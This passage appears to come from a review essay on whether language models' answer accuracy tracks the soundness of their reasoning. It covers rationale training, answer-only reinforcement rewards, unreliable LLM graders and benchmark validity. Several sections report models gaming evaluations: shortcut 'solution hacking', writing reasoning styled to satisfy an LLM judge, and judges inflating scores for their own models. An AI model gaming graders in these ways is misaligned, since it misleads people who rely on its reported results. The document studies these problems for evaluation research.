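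Human annotators also compared models' explanations on tasks the 7-billion-parameter model hadn't trained on. They judged its explanations about as good as Hunyuan-turbo's and better than those of a Qwen model ten times its size that hadn't been fine-tuned. Its explanations were also better than those of a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the task in question. This makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised phrases for one task, but it could still have learned a general style from Hunyuan-turbo, which wrote its training rationales. The annotators didn't rate the label-only model's explanations, so we can't tell from this comparison how much training on rationales improved the explanations.

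The benefit depended on an unusual way of combining the labels and rationales. A model in training learns to predict each word of its examples, so if a label is one word long and its rationale is a hundred, nearly all of the training signal comes from the rationale. Shi and colleagues avoided this by averaging the error separately for labels and rationales, then adding the two averages. The more common method, which places the rationale before the label in a single text, performed worse than label-only training. On tasks they had trained on, the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 80.0% with the common method and 88.5% with labels alone.

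The researchers also read 400 cases in which a model chose the right label when it answered directly but the wrong one after reasoning. Most of the errors came from misreading part of the text, and the logic was usually consistent. Writing a full analysis forces the model to interpret passages it could otherwise ignore, so it has more chances to misread one.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, found the same problem in English with the common method of putting rationales before labels. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, once this way and once with labels alone. Adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 datasets but raised it by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets. On 12 datasets, it also made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

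Rationales generally helped more on difficult tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to the gains. If the line slopes downward, as their data show, the predicted gain is zero at a label-only accuracy of about 84%, and above that rationales tend to lower accuracy. Changing the model, the prompt writer or the mix of training tasks didn't reverse the effect on the datasets they rechecked.

The large gains in mathematics are good evidence of better problem-solving, because the score doesn't depend on writing style and the label-only model had also learned the answer format. A model that writes out its working can do a calculation in several small steps. The losses elsewhere are harder to interpret, because Zhu and colleagues didn't grade the trained models' rationales, and lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that the explanations got worse.

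### Training rationales that were right by label only

When collecting training data, Zhu and colleagues applied a common filter and kept a rationale only if it led to the right answer. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) examined the rationales that pass this filter in misinformation detection. The large models that wrote the training data checked each claim in a series of steps, often more than ten, and then labelled it real or fake.

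To estimate the contribution of each step, the researchers removed it and measured how the probability of the label changed:

Δ = log P(label | claim, all steps) − log P(label | claim, all steps except this one)

A positive Δ means that the step made the label more probable. Δ was negative for 43% of the steps in rationales with the right label and 42% of those in rationales with the wrong label, meaning that the label was more probable without these steps. Keeping only the rationales with right labels therefore barely changed the share of such steps.

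The researchers also counted how many of the strongest steps were needed to support the label on their own. Four or fewer were enough in only 13% of the rationales with right labels. This probably makes the rationales look worse than they are, because the published formula requires the selected steps to make the label slightly more probable than the full rationale does.

A step with a negative Δ isn't necessarily bad either, because the metric measures how the step affects a model's confidence, not whether the step is sound. For example, a careful fact-checker who finds one true detail in a false claim should mention it, even though it makes "fake" less probable.

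The study's clearer warning is about what the researchers call over-verification. Strong reasoning models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b check many details and tend to label a claim fake if any one check fails. If the claim really is fake, the rationale passes the filter even when the failed check was trivial. With only two labels, an overly suspicious model will often be right, so the filter can't remove this flaw. The researchers report that over-verified rationales harm the models that learn from them.

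### How the prompt and the marking program affect the gains

Apparent gains from instruction tuning can also depend on how researchers run the test. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, which have learned only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem and received credit if at least one was right.

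On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-3-70B scored 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5% when the prompt contained eight solved examples. Without the examples, the tuned version scored almost 33 points lower than the base version. But on the harder problems in Math-500, tuning raised a small Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%.

The results also depended on the program used to mark the answers. On Math-500, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version under the standard program, but only 0.8 points below under another program, Math-Verify. The tuned version of Kimi-K2 scored slightly above its base version under one program and slightly below it under the other. The programs have to extract an answer from mathematical notation, so they can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

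Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on intrinsic reasoning ability, but their design can't establish this. They sampled the base models' answers from several different first words and the tuned models' answers by ordinary random sampling, so the two groups differed in sampling method as well as tuning. Nobody checked the reasoning, and 20 attempts leave room for many lucky guesses. The results do show that a test of tuning needs more than one prompt and more than one marking program to rule out format-following.

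### Rewarding right answers in mathematics

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can improve reasoning, even though it might be expected to have the same weakness as the label filter. Under such a reward, flawed reasoning earns full credit whenever the answer is right.

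They were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who used a measure called Pass@K, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in K attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base models could already produce all the correct reasoning, and that training only made it more frequent while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve.

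Wen and colleagues object that giving a model more attempts also gives it more chances to guess the answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a problem with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

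Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem. C of them have the right answer, and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning. Then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

where "n choose K" is the number of ways to pick K items from n. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 also has correct reasoning, Pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

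The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two easier problem sets. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those in the training data.

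### Why an answer-only reward can work

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let p be the probability that the model reasons correctly about a question, α the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the probability after incorrect reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β.

The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. It makes responses more likely if they earn more than the average and less likely if they earn less. Before a scaling step that doesn't affect the signs, the expected difference from the average is

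correct reasoning: α − [pα + (1 − p)β] = (1 − p)(α − β)

incorrect reasoning: β − [pα + (1 − p)β] = −p(α − β)

Correct reasoning becomes more likely as long as α is greater than β. For example, with p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the reward is 0.49 above average for correct reasoning and 0.21 below average for incorrect reasoning.

The argument depends on α being greater than β, which is plausible for mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. With two labels, even a random guess gives β = 0.5, so correct reasoning has less of an advantage. If a model's bias leads to the right label more often than its careful reasoning does, β exceeds α and training strengthens the bias. The argument also does not establish whether the improvement carries over to new questions, which Wen and colleagues could only test by experiment.

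Even when it works, the method leaves some bad reasoning in place. Once every attempt at a question gets the right answer, none scores above the average, so the model stops learning from that question. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model reached this point after about 400 steps on most of the training questions they tracked. At that stage, the median share of right answers that had correct reasoning was about 0.7.

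Format-following can't easily explain the difference in CoT-Pass@K at 1,024 attempts, because a model that only sometimes formats its answers correctly would still succeed at least once. Learned style is a more serious possibility, because a small language model judged the reasoning, and DAPO-Qwen-32B may have learned to write reasoning in which that judge finds no errors.

Wen and colleagues also tested the quality of the reasoning by training new copies of the base model on reasoning from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages scored higher on the AIME, and those trained on reasoning from the final stage almost matched DAPO-Qwen-32B. This would be unlikely if the reasoning had only become more pleasing to the judge.

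### Where answer-only rewards fell short

The visual-persuasion task is closer to the case where the argument is weak, because it has only two labels and the untrained models strongly favoured one of them. They recognised 81% to 100% of the persuasive images, but only 50% to 61% of the images they called persuasive were persuasive. A rationale that praised the image therefore often earned a reward regardless of its quality. With reinforcement learning, the models averaged 65.8% when training adjusted only the answer and 61.8% when it also adjusted the rationale, compared with 73.3% for label-only training.

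The reward also did not penalise rationales that contradicted the label. In one group of responses that Lee and colleagues examined, 17 of the 21 contradictory rationales came with the right label. One of these rationales described a picture as an effective warning against putting flammable items near a gas stove, but the model correctly labelled the picture unpersuasive. But with answer-only rewards, the share of Qwen's rationales that fitted the image rose from 69% to 87%, although LLaVA's fell slightly.

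*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning often relied on a caption when the prompt included one, then wrote reasoning that fitted it. Correct captions helped the models considerably, but less when a disclaimer accompanied them. A rationale that appears to describe the picture may therefore be justifying an answer that came from the caption. Because this finding describes the models after training, it doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning caused the problem.

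### Rewarding the argument instead of the answer

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took the opposite approach, rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments and then testing whether its judgements improved. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma conflicted. Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, wrote eight arguments at a time from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the winners.

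| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more consistent but its judgement didn't improve, and its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The researchers ran each training setup only once, but two variants of the training both raised consistency without improving judgement.

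Learned style explains much of the change. The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often. Among the style features that changed consistently, "must", "should" and similar words were most strongly associated with the reward. The gain in consistency didn't require training. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the options swapped places.

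The arguments may not have become better, so the experiment doesn't show that better arguments lead to worse judgements. Before training, when the judge chose the same argument in both orders, its choice matched people's preferences 78.5% of the time. But that test used arguments written by people, and nobody asked human readers to rate the trained model's arguments.

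## How reliable are the graders of reasoning?

If training makes a model's explanations more convincing but no better, a grader who can't tell the difference will record an improvement. Every measured gap or correlation between label accuracy and rationale accuracy therefore depends on how well graders judge reasoning, which is much harder than marking a final answer. When Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare final answers to olympiad problems with the answer key, it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800. The best LLM judges of whole olympiad proofs agree with people less than 90% of the time, even when they only have to pass or fail each proof.

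### Five ways to grade a rationale

The easiest method is to measure a rationale's similarity to a reference text, for example by counting shared words. This penalises good arguments that the reference leaves out and can reward bad ones that use the same words. The rationale "the drug raised blood pressure" almost perfectly matches the reference "the drug lowered blood pressure".

A rubric lists the points that a good answer should make, so the grade depends less on wording. But a rationale can earn credit for separate statements that don't fit together, and a correct solution that uses an unexpected method may earn very little. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reduces the second problem by grouping the reference solutions by approach and writing a rubric for each group.

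An LLM judge can work with a reference, a rubric or neither. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews the known weaknesses of such judges. The order of two responses can affect which one a judge chooses, and judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality. Two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

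Human experts can follow an argument that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

A formal checker, such as the program Saparov and He used on their puzzles, tests each step by logic alone. This only works if the reasoning can be translated into logic, which rules out most arguments about media bias. A strict checker can also reject a good argument because of one minor error.

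### Model graders in 2025

*Proof or Bluff* compared model graders with experts on the 2025 US olympiad. Eleven models attempted the six problems four times each, and two experts independently graded the solutions to each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. The researchers then gave three models the same solutions to grade, along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading. The table shows the average scores for six of the 11 models.

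| Model that wrote the solutions | Experts | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

In the worst case of inflation, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, almost 22 times the 0.9 that the experts gave them. The inflation also varied between models, so it can distort their ranking. Across all 11 models, o3-mini's scores correlate with the experts' at only 0.18, and Claude 3.7's at 0.29. o4-mini's scores correlate better, at 0.65, but it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than the experts' grades would justify.

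Luong and colleagues built a test of grading, IMO-GradingBench, from 1,000 proofs that human experts had graded. Each model is given only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories from correct to incorrect. The categories are roughly equal in size, so guessing would get about 25% right. The best model, o3, classified 54.0% correctly.

Luong and colleagues' own automatic grader seems far better, since its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. This is partly because it had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and partly because each average covers 30 problems, so many errors on single proofs cancel out. A grader can therefore rank models well even if its grade for any one proof is doubtful. This one sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but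 unconventional solutions.

### Better judges, different pass rates

Newer judges do much better when they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reduced the IMO-GradingBench task to pass or fail, where a pass meant at least 6 of 7 points. On a sample of 200 proofs, five judges agreed with the human verdict 80% to 88% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs had failing grades. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost $0.32 instead of $32.45.

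Grayzel then ran the three cheaper judges on all 1,000 proofs. People had passed 34% of them. In the table, precision is the share of the proofs a judge passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of the proofs people passed that the judge also passed. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how many proofs each judge passed.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Proofs passed (%) |
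|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2 | 71.6 | 88.9 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1 | 64.0 | 95.3 | 51 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3 | 74.4 | 91.2 | 42 |
| Pass only if all three agree | 87.9 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 31 |

The same proofs would have a rationale accuracy of 31% under the strictest rule and 51% under Gemma. This 20-point difference is larger than the gap of 6 to 12 points that ViLBias reports. About one in eight of DeepSeek's verdicts differs from the human verdict, and its pass rate matches the human one only because its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. Even under the strictest rule, about one in seven passes is wrong.

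Switching judges partway through a study can look like a change in the models being graded. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, on a scale of 0 to 7. The human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### How often experts agree

Experts also disagree, so no judge can be expected to match all of them. *GTBench* (2026) tested models on graph theory and had experts and an LLM judge assess the proofs. Cohen's kappa between two experts was 0.57 under one prompt and 0.52 under another. Kappa between the LLM judge and each expert ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

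Even when agreement is similar, the judge and the experts may notice different mistakes. On one topic, the experts classified the main errors as hallucinations, while the judge classified them as use of a wrong algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions in long proofs.

Agreement between graders also depends on the grading scale. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90% agreement between people who mark competition proofs as either right or wrong. When the paper's own two experts graded 48 proofs from 0 to 7, they gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. The experts' quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.76, while none of the 20 models tested reached 0.70.

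### When a marking scheme makes graders lenient

Ospanov and colleagues created the 48 proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad. Models graded them with no help, and then with both a marking scheme and a reference solution. The table shows how far the models' average grade was above (+) or below (−) the experts' grade, and the weighted kappa between the models' and experts' grades.

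| Grader | Error without help (points) | Error with help (points) | Kappa without help | Kappa with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +2.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.1 | +1.5 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.0 | +1.9 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.6 | +1.4 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The first three, which the researchers describe as smaller models, became more lenient and agreed less with the experts. GPT-5 also became more lenient but agreed more with the experts. The models received the marking scheme and the reference solution together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

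The first step of one proof about sharing out cupcakes set up the wrong graph, and the experts gave the proof 0. Kimi-K2.5, grading without help, listed six major problems and gave it 0.7 points on average. With help, the model gave it full marks in all 16 attempts, and its output described the same graph as "a viable reformulation". Ospanov and colleagues think smaller models treat each line of a marking scheme as a separate question. If a line awards points for using Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, the model would award them whenever the proof uses the theorem, even on the wrong graph.

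The planted errors may exaggerate this effect. A proof made by damaging the reference solution still follows its outline, so it matches the marking scheme unusually well. In the same paper's results on ProofBench, a separate collection of model-written proofs, the small model Qwen3.5-9B agreed with experts better with help (0.70) than without it (0.47), and it was also less lenient. A marking scheme probably misleads small graders mainly when a bad proof closely resembles a good one. Training on model-written rationales could make such proofs more common.

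Asking the same judge repeatedly won't fix leniency. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, so taking the most common grade hardly changed its agreement with the experts. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, repeated grading by a small Nemotron model did help, because a single attempt was far from the human grade on about 8 of 90 proofs. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference, since Ospanov and colleagues chose a setting that makes a model's attempts very similar.

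Forcing the judge to consider other grades worked better. Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the best case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then assess how well each case held up. This raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average leniency from 1.4 points to 0.3.

### Judges swayed by a correct answer

A correct final answer can also distract a judge from bad reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested this with solutions to math problems that had a valid answer but invalid reasoning. The researchers created them in four ways: removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a model write a circular argument. The judge graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

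All nine models did well on the study's three controls. They solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the good solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. But when the reasoning was bad and the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 noticed the flaw only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The largest drop in a model's score from solving the problems to grading these solutions was 73 points. Models trained to check individual steps failed in similar ways.

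The researchers also tested 195 American adults on easier problems from the same collection. The adults solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws, so a correct answer misled them much less than it misled most of the models.

Some of the models' failures are debatable. People were close to chance at noticing a deleted step, and how much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of convention. In one example, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that the researchers call circular. The problem is about a boy who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites invented laws, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and then concludes that there must be 20 trucks because 20 plus its double is 60. The solution is badly written, but its last step is a valid check of the answer.

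Another experiment, on four open models, is better evidence that the answer itself affects the grading. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, which changed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts. This alone doesn't prove bias, since a grader should reject a wrong answer anyway.

The models' comments are more informative. In another version, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the models' internal representation of the right answer with that of the wrong one. The models then criticised flawed steps they had previously overlooked or excused. Another LLM classified these comments, but it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample, so the size of the change is uncertain.

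The most important grading error for comparing label accuracy with reasoning quality is accepting an unsound rationale because its answer is correct. This raises the reasoning score and brings it closer to label accuracy, even though the reasoning is no better.

Ordinary validation can easily miss a judge's poor grading of solutions in which only the answer or only the reasoning is right. Suppose that in 90 of 100 test solutions, the answer and the reasoning are either both right or both wrong. A judge that grades 95% of these correctly, but only half of the other ten, still has an overall accuracy of 90.5%.

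In ViLBias, GPT-4o saw the true label while it graded the rationales. Hiding the label may not be enough, because a strong judge can often work out the answer. The judges in the solution-hacking study didn't see the answer key, and they found only 61% of the cases that experts had confirmed.

### How grading errors change the correlation

Random errors and answer-driven errors have opposite effects on the correlation between labels and rationales. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its rationale is sound for 420 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Three graders then assess all the rationales:

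- A perfect grader accepts exactly the sound ones.
- A random grader reverses the correct verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer.
- An answer-driven grader accepts half of the unsound rationales that come with right answers and rejects half of the sound ones that come with wrong answers.

| Grader | Accepted, answer right | Accepted, answer wrong | Rationale accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Correlation across questions |
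|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 420 | 60 | 48.0 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Random | 392 | 96 | 48.8 | 21.2 | 0.22 |
| Answer-driven | 560 | 30 | 59.0 | 11.0 | 0.65 |

Random grading errors weaken the correlation between right answers and sound rationales, because graders fail some sound rationales for right answers and pass some unsound ones for wrong answers. These errors barely change the gap between classification accuracy and rationale accuracy here, but only because the true rationale accuracy is close to 50%. If it were 80%, the same errors would lower the measured rationale accuracy to 68%. Errors that occur because the answer sways the grader's judgment of the rationale nearly double the correlation and halve the gap.

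When comparing whole models, random grading errors do less harm because they partly cancel out over many questions. Models X and Y from the earlier example have label accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 and rationale accuracies of 0.56 and 0.63. If 20% of the grader's verdicts are reversed at random, the expected rationale scores become about 0.54 and 0.58. Y still leads, but by 4 points instead of 7, so a small test is more likely to rank the models wrongly.

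Answer-driven errors can reverse the ranking however large the test is. If the grader accepts half of the unsound rationales that come with right answers, the share of right answers with a passing rationale rises from 70% to 85% for X and from 90% to 95% for Y. X then scores 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and Y scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, so X leads on both labels and rationales, and the two scores appear to agree.

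Researchers can correct for these errors if experts recheck a sample of right answers. Let t be the share of sound rationales that the judge accepts in that sample, and f the share of unsound ones it accepts. If s is the true share of right answers with sound reasoning, the judge will report

s′ = t·s + f·(1 − s), so s = (s′ − f) / (t − f)

For the answer-driven grader in the table, s′ is 560/700 = 0.8, t is 1 and f is 0.5, so the correction gives the true value of 0.6. The sample must contain only right answers. Most judges easily reject bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, so including those cases would make f look too low. The correction becomes unreliable when t and f are close. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.8, an error of 1 point in s′ changes the estimate of s by 10 points.

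## When one score may stand in for the other

Correcting for a judge's errors gives a better estimate of how often a model reasons soundly, but it takes experts' time. Label accuracy takes almost no effort to compute. Whether it can stand in for an assessment of the reasoning depends on how people will use the score.

### Validity belongs to a use of a score

In educational testing, validity concerns how people interpret and use a test's scores in a particular setting, as Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) explain in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they want more clarity when readers take the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

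*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks as one way to determine whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Label accuracy may be enough for a regulator who worries about what a model could do, because the regulator may not care whether it finds answers by derivation or by trial and error. It isn't enough for a teacher who wants pupils to learn from the model's working.

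Developers of benchmarks often leave such questions open. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and a claim that the tasks resemble real work could count as evidence. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other articles couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately.

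### Testing whether label accuracy measures reasoning

According to Kearns, scores on benchmarks that test the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its score on a history quiz as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics benchmark, the scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

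In 1959, Campbell and Fiske combined these requirements in the multitrait-multimethod test, which measures several abilities ("traits") in each of several formats ("methods"). *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods* (Messick, 1991) applies the idea to written and multiple-choice answers. Messick asks whether the two formats have enough in common for both scores to be read as signs of the same trait.

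To find out whether label accuracy measures reasoning, researchers would need to test each model on at least two abilities, knowledge and reasoning, in at least two formats, choosing an option and writing an explanation. In the knowledge tests, the model would choose facts from a list and explain comparable facts in writing. In the reasoning tests, it would work from invented premises, so that stored facts don't help. It would choose the conclusion that follows in one test and write out a derivation in the other. Graders would have to judge the derivation without giving credit for the conclusion, because that credit would create part of the correlation between the two reasoning scores.

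Label accuracy would be a good substitute if the two reasoning tests correlated strongly, and clearly more strongly than the two multiple-choice tests did. Stevens and Clauser's *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement* describes a case where this kind of substitution fails. The study compared a multiple-choice language test with a graded essay, both meant to measure skills such as punctuation and correct usage, in two groups of about 4,000 children each.

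| Scores compared | What a high correlation suggests | Average, 1994–95 group | Average, 1996–97 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different formats | Both formats measure the skill | 0.373 | 0.237 |
| Different skills, same format | The format affects the scores, or the skills overlap | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Different skills, different formats | The skills overlap | 0.368 | 0.226 |

Two scores for the same skill in different formats correlated hardly more strongly than two scores for different skills in different formats. The essay's four scores came from a single piece of writing, each on a scale of only 1 to 3, and the children took the two tests in different school years. These limitations lower every correlation between the formats, but they don't explain why matching the skill made almost no difference.

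Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) had to adapt the test in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* because existing AI benchmarks don't combine abilities and formats systematically. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. In one check, they took pairs of benchmarks and tested whether assuming a separate ability for each, instead of one shared ability, better predicted a model's answers to single questions. For pairs with one knowledge benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, assuming separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011. The gain was 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, so knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were no more distinct from each other than reasoning benchmarks were among themselves. The method can detect a difference, since the gain was 0.062 for pairs in which one benchmark tests whether models refuse harmful requests and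 the other tests whether they refuse too much.

Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared ability did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether an LLM judge scored them, sharing an ability no longer made rankings more similar. This suggests that LLM judges' scores and label accuracy measure partly different things, although one of those things may be the judge's own preferences.

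The finding about knowledge and reasoning is weaker than it looks because the analysis didn't control for general ability. The models with public weights ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in general ability make most capability tests correlate. Knowledge and reasoning might correlate less among models of similar strength.

A label score can also reflect reasoning when the benchmark's name suggests that it measures something else. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is "Not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the models tested, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

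### Why research on human exams may not carry over

For people, multiple-choice and written scores often agree much better. Schult and Sparfeldt cite a 2003 synthesis by Rodriguez, who found an average correlation close to 1 when both formats used the same question text. In their own analysis of international school tests, they found that the two formats predicted German pupils' grades equally well in reading and almost equally well in mathematics, with correlations of about 0.5.

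*On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) uses a design close to the one that a study of models would need. In it, 199 pupils took 12 tests made by putting mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension questions into three formats. The format made little difference in mathematics, but written answers to the verbal questions appeared to measure something slightly different.

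Not every study finds multiple-choice and written questions interchangeable. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* examined several years of introductory economics classes and found that the part of students' written scores that multiple-choice scores couldn't explain helped predict their results on a later exam. The written answers therefore contained additional information about learning.

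Even a correlation close to 1 in people wouldn't justify using one score in place of the other for models. A pupil who can pick the right option can usually also say something sensible about it, because both depend on what the pupil has understood. A model can do one without the other, for example by defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it. The human studies also used scores on written answers, where a short correct answer may get a high score even if nobody checks the argument behind it.

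Kearns gives further reasons why statistics developed for people may mislead when researchers apply them to models. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so the published models are not a representative sample. The population also changes quickly as new models replace old ones. Finally, a model's size affects most of its scores. Kearns reviews two earlier studies in which the correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.56 and 0.73 respectively, which makes specific abilities hard to distinguish.

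### Why agreement disappears among the leaders

A correlation usually weakens when the data cover only a narrow range of one variable, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The solution-hacking study by Ren and colleagues is an example. It reports the accuracy of 11 models and their derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only right answers reached without a shortcut. The table shows the five most accurate models. The other six have the same rank on both measures.

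| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 1 | 38.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 2 | 41.7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 3 | 34.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 4 | 37.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 5 | 40.4 | 2 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is 18 whether we include all 11 models or only these five:

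all 11 models: 1 − (6 × 18) / (11 × 120) = 0.92

top five: 1 − (6 × 18) / (5 × 24) = 0.10

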